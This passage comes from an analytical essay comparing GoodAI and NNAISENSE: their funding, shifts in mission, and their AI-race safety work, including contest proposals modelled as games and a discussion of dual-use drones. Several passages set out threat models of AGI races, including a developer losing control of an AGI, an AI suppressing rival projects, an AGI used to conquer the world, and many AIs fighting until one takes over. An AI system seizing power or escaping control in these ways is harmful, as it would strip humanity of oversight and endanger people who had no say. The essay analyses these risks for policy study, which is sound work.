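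GoodAI's funding was open to individual scientists, research groups, private companies and even students, its spokesman Will Millership said in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge*. Projects usually lasted one to two years, and GoodAI paid every six months if the work was going well. In return, it received a non-exclusive licence to use and develop the results, so recipients could still use them elsewhere.

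Applicants had to show how their project would advance Badger, but the resulting papers cover much more, including a formal account of what makes a system an agent, a method for a robot hand to handle many objects, and a way of generating content for games. An investor expecting a return would probably not have paid for this research, so the grants are good evidence that Rosa's money gave GoodAI unusual freedom.

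### NNAISENSE's customers and investors

NNAISENSE already had Audi and ACATIS as customers when startupticker.ch reported Alma Mundi Ventures' Series A investment in January 2017. The announcement did not include the amount, but Alma Mundi's first fund normally invested between $500,000 and $5 million in a company. A typical investment would therefore have been at most half of what Rosa originally committed to GoodAI.

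The German glassmaker SCHOTT invested in NNAISENSE in late 2018 and received a seat on its board. Startupticker called SCHOTT the lead investor in the Series B round and put its annual revenue at more than €2 billion. SCHOTT's finance chief, Jens Schulte, told Printed Electronics Now that he expected the partnership to increase productivity in SCHOTT's factories.

When the round closed, Capital Riesgo named Samsung Ventures as lead investor, alongside SCHOTT and Repsol Energy Ventures, the venture arm of a Spanish energy company. SCHOTT may have led the first part of the round and Samsung the second. Owler's *Nnaisense Funding History* dates the last investment to December 2019 and lists another Series A investment in January 2018. Owler puts the total raised at $0 because it has no amounts for any of the rounds.

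NNAISENSE's revenue is not public either, so it is impossible to tell whether customers or investors paid most of the salaries. The glassmaker SCHOTT and the machine tool maker TRUMPF were both customers and investors, and ACATIS went from customer to owner when it bought the company in 2025. A venture fund makes money if the company becomes more valuable, whatever it sells, but SCHOTT could also benefit from better control of its melting tanks, even if its shares in NNAISENSE never rose in value.

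### Method, product and purpose

A company can greatly change its methods or products without giving up its original aim. Mission drift is a change of purpose, in which the company's work starts to serve a different goal from the one it was founded for.

| Change | GoodAI | NNAISENSE |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A new architecture in 2016, Badger in 2019, then language models | Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, then causal models for factories and generative models for markets |
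| Product | Games with trainable characters, then *AI People* and drones | Custom industrial systems, then ARC, then an investing model |
| Purpose | From research on general AI to applying AI | From general AI to industrial control, then to investing for ACATIS |

GoodAI changed its method early and repeatedly, but these changes were compatible with its original purpose. In January 2016, six months after announcing the company, Rosa wrote that the team was starting its brain architecture "completely from scratch". The Pong and maze demonstrations had only been warm-up tasks and were unrelated to the new design. Rosa had become chief technology officer as well as chief executive, so he paid for the research, led it and decided when to abandon it. He expected 2016 to prove his ideas right or wrong, but it did not, and GoodAI later replaced the architecture again.

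Games were also part of GoodAI's original plan. MCV's *Keen Software CEO invests $10m in new AI firm* reported at the company's launch that its technology would have both gaming and more general uses. But Rosa had meant to use games to train a general AI, while *AI People* relied on language models that other companies had trained.

In *My review of 2024 plans and predictions*, Rosa (2025) described "a significant transformation in GoodAI's mission" in 2024. He wrote that because so many other companies were working on language models and AI infrastructure, GoodAI could move from fundamental AGI research to the second stage of its mission, applying AI to help humanity.

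GoodAI's move to applied work was a change of purpose, though there is some case for calling it a second stage. The company's 2016 mission was to develop general AI in order to help humanity, so general AI was partly a means to an end. Rosa had also told prg.ai that research would eventually lead to early technology, which GoodAI would test on business problems, and the company's website still gives general AI as the long-term goal. But Rosa was talking about GoodAI's own technology, whereas the company ended up applying mostly a combination of other companies' language models and its own memory and control software. It had also stopped looking for a general learning architecture.

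NNAISENSE kept its original purpose a little longer than its standard self-description suggests. By November 2018 that description no longer mentioned general AI, but the same Printed Electronics Now article quotes Schmidhuber saying that NNAISENSE worked on industrial processes "with the ultimate goal of creating general-purpose artificial intelligence". He said this in the announcement of the glassmaker SCHOTT's investment, so he evidently did not think SCHOTT would object. By August 2020 the company described its purpose as purely industrial. Samsung and Repsol had joined by then, but so had several more industrial customers.

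ARC, NNAISENSE's control system for whole factories, is harder to classify, because it served the company's original aim only if it was a real step towards a general system. The investing model is much easier to classify, since NNAISENSE now develops it only for ACATIS.

### Did the money cause the changes?

How long GoodAI kept going is the best evidence that a founder's money protects research. It published ToyArchitecture and Badger without having to find a buyer for either, and continued with Badger until at least late 2021. NNAISENSE's customers, by contrast, asked for particular systems from the beginning. Rajeev Singh-Molares of Alma Mundi mentioned the company's projects with Audi and ACATIS when he explained what had impressed him about it.

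However, investors may have chosen NNAISENSE because they liked the direction it was already taking, rather than changed that direction. The company already had customers, and it planned to use Alma Mundi's money to serve more of them. Investors did not end its fundamental research either. NNAISENSE's researchers published work on upside-down reinforcement learning in December 2019, the month of the last recorded investment, and the Bayesian Flow Networks paper followed in 2023.

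GoodAI may also have changed because Rosa's money ran out, and the timing fits fairly well. By April 2023 the original $10 million was gone, and he was in San Francisco looking for another $10–20 million from investors. GoodAI began seeking money for its drones more than two years later.

But at $2 million a year, Rosa would already have spent roughly $8–10 million by April 2021, though costs may have been lower in 2021. He said then that he was not looking for investors, and GoodAI was still increasing its grants to outside researchers. This suggests that a shrinking fund was not enough to change his plans. By his own account, the difference in 2023 was that language models had given GoodAI something it could sell.

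Language models therefore explain GoodAI's change of method better than money does. They also made a new purpose more attractive. Rosa had told prg.ai that researchers should choose projects that nobody else is working on. By that rule, GoodAI had a reason to leave the field once many larger companies were building increasingly general models. The rule explains GoodAI's next projects less well, since other companies were also making game characters and autonomous drones.

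By the time GPT-3 came out in 2020, NNAISENSE had been working for industrial customers for years and had largely stopped presenting general AI as its purpose, so the success of language models cannot explain this shift.

Team size is a more plausible common cause. A team of 20 to 30 people struggles to do fundamental research and build a reliable product at the same time, so a demanding customer or a new product can change what most of the staff do. Rosa also told Forbes that he needed investors to scale the work beyond what he could afford. But both companies were already small when they were aiming for general AI, so size can explain why they were vulnerable to a change of purpose but not when it happened.

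The founders' other commitments explain even less. In 2015 Rosa was chief executive and chief technology officer of both his companies and was about to start designing new games, but GoodAI kept to general AI. By April 2023, when GoodAI was turning to commercial products, he was spending 90% of his time on it. Schmidhuber's divided attention may have given Gomez and the customers more influence, but he was already scientific director of IDSIA in January 2017, when NNAISENSE still called itself an AGI start-up.

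A simpler explanation is that neither company's research had produced anything close to general AI. Rosa told prg.ai in 2022 that Badger had no practical results yet, and that the harshest criticism he had heard was that GoodAI had not shown it to be more efficient than the alternatives. NNAISENSE had good methods for training controllers but no agent that could learn one unrelated task after another. If either company had made clear progress towards such an agent, its backers would have had a strong reason to keep paying for it. Without it, work on factories and games offered a much quicker return.

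The source of the money still mattered because it determined how long each company could wait for results. Rosa could wait for years or change direction without having to persuade anyone. NNAISENSE had to satisfy several customers and investors, which may have kept its work more varied until ACATIS bought it and gave it a single task. Two companies are too few to show how large this effect was, especially as their founders, fields and customers also differed.

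GoodAI's drone project could be a clearer test of how investors' money affects a company's aims. Rosa said in 2022 that GoodAI was looking into drones partly because some of its staff were passionate about them. The planned spin-off, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, is now approaching funds that specialise in start-ups and in dual-use or defence technology, although Rosa plans to begin with civilian rescue and industrial inspection. If defence investors come in and the company gives those uses lower priority before any customer has asked for a change, the effect of the investors' money will be much easier to see than it was at NNAISENSE.

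## How much attention did each company pay to safety?

GoodAI's public work on safety was mostly about the AI race, in which developers competing to build advanced AI first may neglect safety or break agreements. In 2017 and 2018 it held workshops on the subject and paid for a contest. At NNAISENSE, Steunebrink worked on how to keep a single self-improving system within limits set by people.

### The AI Roadmap Institute

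Rosa and his team founded the AI Roadmap Institute to collect and compare research groups' plans for reaching general AI. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* describes two kinds of roadmap, one for the technical route to general AI and one for keeping humanity safe, including in the years after somebody builds general AI. The institute's stated purpose was "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence", which assumes that speed and safety are compatible.

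GoodAI called the institute independent, and outsiders such as Roman Yampolskiy and José Hernández-Orallo advised it. But GoodAI's list of the institute's team consists largely of GoodAI staff, with Rosa as founder and Jan Feyereisl as executive director, so it makes sense to treat the institute's work as GoodAI's.

### Avoiding the precipice

On May 29, 2017, six people met at GoodAI's office in Prague to discuss how a race to build AGI might start and how to prevent it. One of them was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) predicts that the first AGI's abilities would grow exponentially, so its rivals would have great difficulty catching up. Being first would then be worth so much that developers might stop giving priority to "lengthy and tedious" safety work.

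This is Rosa's 2015 argument about self-improving machines from the point of view of whoever comes second. Both versions are weaker if progress slows, because a rival can then catch up and a developer loses less by taking time to test its system.

Afanasjeva and colleagues wanted developers to begin by cooperating where they had little to lose, and to build trust gradually. Because people disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, the group suggested working together on problems that already mattered, such as bias and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs). This work would be useful on any timescale. They also proposed an "AI safety helpline", which would give any developer free and anonymous access to safety research, so a secretive company could use it without revealing its plans. Acting on the advice would still take time, though, which is the main disadvantage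 for a company in a race.

GoodAI also drew a roadmap of what might happen to an imaginary company, C1, that built the first AGI. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) explains the finished version, which has three scenarios:

| Scenario | What C1 and its rivals do | Where it could lead |
|---|---|---|
| Race to a dangerous AGI | C1 fears its rivals, deploys the AGI before it is safe and loses control | Disaster if the AGI improves itself too fast; otherwise developers may join forces and regain control |
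| Race with a focus on safety | Developers work hard on safety, either together or in secret | A safe AGI built by an international body, "United AI"; several competing AGIs; or a monopoly |
| Smooth transition | Narrow AI gradually becomes general | Slower shifts in power and more time to prepare, but the outcome still depends on the creator's motives |

The second scenario is the most useful because it could end badly even if the technology works as intended. C1 could keep its AGI under perfect control and use it to conquer the world, or refuse to share the benefits. GoodAI concluded that the best protection was an alliance of developers that worked on both safety and human well-being. It also acknowledged that finding the right incentives to cooperate at each stage was one of the biggest challenges, and the roadmap does not solve it.

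### Rosa's views on risk and speed

Rosa (2017) wrote in September that it was "vital that the issue of safety is brought to the top of the agenda". After a second workshop, in Tokyo that October, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that people were a greater risk than AI for the time being, and that fearmongering could lead to excessive regulation. They now proposed to guide or manage the AI race, because competition could also be a useful stimulus. They thought a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years, around 2032, but listed several reasons why it might not.

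Rosa and colleagues also pointed out that a race could develop whatever the participants' motives were. Their first example was developers who wanted to build a transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity. Rosa had described GoodAI's mission in almost the same way a year earlier.

GoodAI could reasonably reply that a team of 20 or 30 people had little effect on how fast the field moved, and that working on AGI helped it better understand the developers it wanted to influence. But its first public contest was meant to speed the field up. Rosa and his co-authors suggested a better approach, in which developers write the rules as if they expected somebody else to win. They would then want strict safety checks and a guaranteed share of the benefits, even if their own project had to slow down.

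### The contest

GoodAI then asked the public for ideas in the second round of its General AI Challenge, which ran from January 18 to May 18, 2018. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people from 41 countries registered and sent in 59 entries. The entries had to address two dangers: that developers would neglect safety or agreements in order to move faster, and that only a few people would benefit from the technology.

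Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, explained how he and the other judges chose the winners. They considered each proposal's likely impact, how practical and ethical it was, whether the people involved would accept it, and whether it was new. Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, listed the results:

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | Problems associated with the AI race |
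| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | A classification of global solutions |
| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | A theory of international coordination |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | A framework for managing risks |
| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | Self-regulation |
| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | A guild of AI engineers |

The $15,000 total was less than three days of GoodAI's development costs in 2023.

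### Turchin and Denkenberger: what about everybody else's AI?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, started from a gap in most safety research. A researcher who finds a way to give one AI the right goals has found a local solution. Another developer can still build a dangerous AI the next day. A global solution has to ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous, and Turchin and Denkenberger sorted the possibilities into four classes:

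| Class | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Close the world's 200 or so chip factories | Only a powerful global authority could do it, and there may already be enough computers |
| One AI | The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from building another | Stopping another country's project could be an act of war |
| Many AIs | AIs watch and restrain one another, as an immune system restrains cancer | They might fight each other, or one might take over |
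| Humans inside AI | People become part of the system, for instance through brain implants | The technology is far away, and a stronger AI might later do without the people |

In the "one AI" class, a good local solution can make the global problem worse. If a company in the United States built a well-behaved AI and instructed it to prevent all rival projects, the AI would have to interfere with laboratories in China. If the Chinese government learned of the plan, it would have a reason to attack before the AI was finished. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore considered this approach intrinsically risky.

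Their "many AIs" class needs several projects to succeed at about the same time, so that none can dominate. But they also cited a model of the race by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in which overall risk rises with the number of teams, because it becomes more likely that one of them will be careless. They roughly estimated that there were already 100 AI teams, so they saw little need to encourage more. If the model is right, GoodAI's first contest, which invited hundreds of people to build general agents, slightly increased the risk.

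They rejected a ban as immoral and ineffective, and expected a few large companies to approach superintelligence gradually. This left open how to stop a dangerous AI from emerging inside one of these companies, and how to prevent a war if governments combined AI with their defence systems. The classification is useful for checking whether a plan deals with other people's AI, but it does not include a plan.

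### Aldana: when would two countries cooperate?

Ehrik Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) is about two countries, most likely the United States and China. Each can cooperate by joining a common regime that sets and enforces safety standards, or defect by developing AI outside it. Aldana wanted to predict their choice from their beliefs about AI's benefits and dangers.

For two countries with the same beliefs, Aldana's formulas reduce to three quantities. R is what a country expects to gain from the joint regime:

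R = (chance of a beneficial AI × benefit × the country's share) − (chance of a harmful AI × harm).

V is what it expects from a programme of its own, calculated in the same way but with no sharing. H is the harm it expects from the other country's separate programme. The value of each choice is then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | R − H |
| Defect | R + V | V − H |

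A country that defects alone gets R + V because it stays in the joint regime while secretly running its own programme.

In one of Aldana's examples, a beneficial AI is worth 10 and a harmful one costs 9. The joint regime has a 90% chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 10% chance of a harmful one, and the countries share the benefit equally. For a country working alone the chances are 50% each. So R = 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, V = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and H = 4.5:

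| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Defect | 4.1 | −4 |

Each country would like to cheat while the other cooperates, but if both cheat they get the worst result in the table. Game theorists call this Chicken. The outlook is worse if both countries are confident. When Aldana raised the benefit to 13, lowered the harm to 7 and gave each country a 70% chance of success alone, an open race was worth 4.9 to each and cooperation about 3.1. Both countries would then prefer to race, and negotiators would have little to offer them.

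Believing that the danger is greater can also make cooperation the better choice. If the harm in the first example rises from 9 to 11, V falls to −0.5, and a country does better by cooperating whatever the other country does. This supports one of Aldana's main recommendations, to persuade the public and political leaders to take catastrophic risks seriously.

However, the theory probably makes cooperation look too easy. Aldana called the most favourable case a Stag Hunt, a game in which both sides do best if both cooperate, but wrongly described cooperation as the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. In a real Stag Hunt, a country that expects the other to defect should defect too, so two countries that both want to cooperate may still fail because they don't trust each other. This problem doesn't arise in Aldana's numerical example, because if the second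 country defects, the first still does better by cooperating (−4.91) than by defecting (−10.1). Aldana acknowledged that the theory covers only two countries and a single decision, and that governments would struggle to put numbers on their beliefs.

### Worley: a club for AGI developers

In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, Worley proposed a self-regulatory organisation for companies. This is a voluntary body through which an industry sets its own rules, as the American Medical Association does for doctors. It could certify safety work, share discoveries among its members and inspect members to check that none were racing to build AGI in secret.

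To show what it would be up against, Worley imagined two companies that each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI for a market worth $4 trillion. If they finish together, they split the market and each earns a profit of $1 trillion. If one finishes first, it takes everything and earns $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. A company that has promised to cooperate can keep its promise or race:

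| Profit, in trillions | The other races | The other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $1 | $3 |
| Cooperate | −$1 | $1 |

Each company earns $2 trillion more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Each then earns $1 trillion, the same as if both had cooperated, but with less safety. The table omits the possible harm to everyone else, and that harm is why the companies' interests differ so much from humanity's.

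Worley concluded that penalties of more than $2 trillion would be needed to deter a company from racing. He suggested combining fines, public disapproval and a duty to shut down any AGI built in secret. But if a company had only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 trillion, the value of the whole market. No voluntary club could collect that much, and a company that had won the race might be too powerful to punish.

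Worley partly recognised this problem. He wrote that governments would probably have to enforce some penalties, and that the organisation might have to work with a body such as the United Nations. He also warned that it could keep out qualified researchers or make the industry appear to be doing more about safety than it was. The organisation seems more likely to succeed at modest functions, such as certification and inspection, than at stopping a determined competitor.

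### What came of the proposals?

The judges decided that no entry offered a complete solution. Rosa planned another round to set measurable targets and test how robust the proposals were, but the Challenge ended without it. GoodAI had also dropped its 2017 plan for a separate prize, awarded on the advice of industry leaders, which might have shown whether any company would adopt the winning ideas. Instead, the judges considered likely acceptance as only one of five criteria.

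The contest's traceable results are publications and discussions. Five of the prizewinners joined a panel at a conference in Prague that August, alongside people from the United Nations, the chipmaker Nvidia and the American defence research agency DARPA. *The Yale Review of International Studies* published Aldana's essay. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green developed the classification into a journal article, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019).

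GoodAI's staff also took part in policy discussions. Olga Afanasjeva, who directed the Challenge, helped write *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 strategy meeting of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit. The report recommended early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes, much as GoodAI's workshop had the year before. It would be hard to show that any of this changed what a government or a leading AI company did.

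GoodAI asked in 2017 why a developer should slow down if its rivals might not, and the question is still open. RAND, an American research organisation, later built its own mathematical model of the AGI race, in which each side weighs the advantage of being first against the perceived risks. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Any such delay would need an answer to GoodAI's question.

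### Did GoodAI do technical safety research?

Afanasjeva and colleagues had argued that researchers would learn more about safety from working prototypes than from theory alone. GoodAI had prototypes, but its main published experiments measured how well they learned, communicated and remembered. ToyArchitecture came closest to technical safety work because researchers could inspect its workings, which makes an agent easier to check. But its designers did not test whether such inspection could help them detect or correct dangerous behaviour.

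GoodAI had a reasonable excuse for this. Its agents were guessing hidden numbers and finding rewards on small grids, so they could do very little harm, and experiments on controlling them might not have applied to more capable systems. The excuse became weaker once GoodAI connected language models to real drones. A drone that misunderstands an instruction can fly into somebody, so for Prometheus the company relies on a separate flight controller, propeller guards and collision avoidance. These are sensible precautions for a product, but they have little to do with the problems GoodAI discussed in 2017.

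### Safety inside a single system at NNAISENSE

Turchin and Denkenberger would class Steunebrink's ideas about constraining and teaching self-improving systems as local solutions. Steunebrink did much of this work at IDSIA, but the concern carried over to NNAISENSE, whose factory control system, ARC, has guaranteed operating limits.

Industrial customers don't need a treaty or fine to make them care about this kind of safety, because a factory's owner pays for the damage if a controller overheats a melting tank. A race to AGI is harder to deal with because most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the project.

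Schmidhuber believed that a team of about 25 could build an AGI. If he was right, the proposals that won GoodAI's prizes would be much harder to carry out. Aldana assumed that two governments would control the technology, and Worley assumed that it would cost $1 trillion. Inspectors might be able to watch a few enormous projects, but not every group of 25 good researchers. Rosa and colleagues had noted the same possibility in Tokyo, where they listed a large, expensive project as only one way AGI might arrive.

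### The surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, has compared AGI projects' attention to safety more systematically. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. The corporate projects were more likely than the academic ones to be active on safety and to say they wanted to benefit humanity. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects, including GoodAI and NNAISENSE. Most were not active on safety. Rosa and Afanasjeva suggested projects for the 2020 survey and commented on drafts.

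The 2020 survey used these rules for safety, size and goals:

| Attribute | How the researchers classified a project |
|---|---|
| Safety | Active if it had dedicated efforts; moderate if it only acknowledged the issues; dismissive if it rejected the concerns; otherwise unspecified |
| Size | Five levels, based on full-time staff and other signs such as funding and publications; medium meant roughly 15 to 30 people |
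| Goals | Only what the project or its team explicitly stated, such as benefiting humanity, gaining knowledge or making a profit |

A project could be rated active on safety without doing much. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave this rating to a small American company, Cognitive Science & Solutions, because its website described its AI as trustworthy, explainable and reliable. They rated CommAI, the Facebook project that supplied the environment for GoodAI's first contest, as moderate. Facebook had helped found a partnership concerned about safety, but CommAI itself showed no direct involvement. GoodAI's workshops and prizes were a much more substantial effort than Cognitive Science & Solutions' description of its AI, but the scale had no rating above active. The scale also did not separate policy work from technical research, the most important distinction in GoodAI's case.

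Judged only by their 2018 staff numbers, both companies were in the survey's medium size range. GoodAI's mission combined the two most common goals in the survey, benefiting humanity and gaining knowledge.

NNAISENSE had turned to industry, but it probably qualified because the researchers counted any project active at some point between 2018 and 2020, and Schmidhuber was still talking about general AI in 2018.

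Both surveys relied only on published information, so they are better evidence of how much a project said about safety than of how much it did. The researchers warned that a project's real attributes might differ. GoodAI published its workshops, roadmaps and contest results because it wanted others to join in. NNAISENSE built custom systems for manufacturers, so it had less reason to publish its internal safety procedures and may have promised its customers not to.

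### Killer robots and dual-use drones

Fitzgerald and colleagues could identify military connections for only nine of the 72 projects. Three years earlier, both GoodAI and Schmidhuber had taken a public position on military AI. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, usually understood as weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) lists Schmidhuber among the signatories, as the founder of NNAISENSE. The signatories warned that such weapons would let wars be fought faster than people can comprehend, and that terrorists and despots could use them against innocent people.

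Two days after the letter's release, GoodAI (2017) announced under a headline supporting a ban on "killer robots" that it had signed too. It evidently took the argument seriously, since *Avoiding the Precipice*, by Afanasjeva and colleagues, repeated the letter's sentence about a Pandora's box that would be hard to close and applied it to AGI.

Soon afterwards, Rosa and colleagues asked whether banning autonomous weapons was a good idea and what would happen if other parties ignored the ban. These were among the questions they published after the Tokyo workshop. They are fair questions, because a country that obeys a ban while its enemy secretly breaks it is in the same position as the cooperating company in Worley's table.

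NNAISENSE's later work on factories and investing does not conflict with the letter. GoodAI's position is more complicated, because the company now calls its Prometheus drones "dual-use by design" and is open to defence applications that fit "European security and democratic values". It mentions defence and medical logistics in contested environments as future uses.

Most of this is compatible with what GoodAI signed in 2017. The letter was about a particular kind of weapon, and its signatories did not promise to refuse military customers or money. Whether there is a conflict depends on what the drones do:

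| Possible military use | Does it conflict with a ban on lethal autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|
| Mapping a building or carrying medical supplies | No |
| Finding people for soldiers, who decide whether to fire | No, as long as the soldiers really make the decision |
| Choosing people to attack and attacking them without a human decision | Yes |

GoodAI has not announced any plan for the last of these uses, but its stated conditions would not rule it out. The condition of "European security and democratic values" restricts who may use the drones and for what purpose, but a European democracy could meet it while using a weapon that chooses its own targets.

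GoodAI's policy on human control leaves a similar gap. The company wants to keep a person "in command, but not on the sticks", so people set the goals and limits while the drones handle flying and coordination. This works well for a search. If a firefighter asks the drones to look for people on the second floor, it doesn't matter much which room they enter first. But if an officer ordered armed drones to clear the same floor of enemies, the drones would still decide whom to kill.

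The drones' main selling point is that they are meant to work where radio signals fail, but in those places nobody outside the building could approve or stop an individual attack. If GoodAI licenses its software, other manufacturers might also install it on aircraft that GoodAI did not design. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who supported the 2017 letter, was worried about this combination of autonomy and large numbers, and warned of "vast swarms of lethal microdrones".

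GoodAI's justification for the project has changed more than its formal position. The company says of autonomous drones, "This tech will exist; the question is who builds it and where." A developer in an AI race could use the same argument to keep going, since stopping would only let somebody else win. The argument is reasonable for building rescue drones in Europe, and one can support an international ban while preparing for the possibility that others will break it. But it sets no limit on what to build, because it applies just as well to a lethal drone as to one that maps buildings. GoodAI could settle the matter by ruling out weapons that choose their own targets, and could still do all the rescue, mapping and logistics work it has described.
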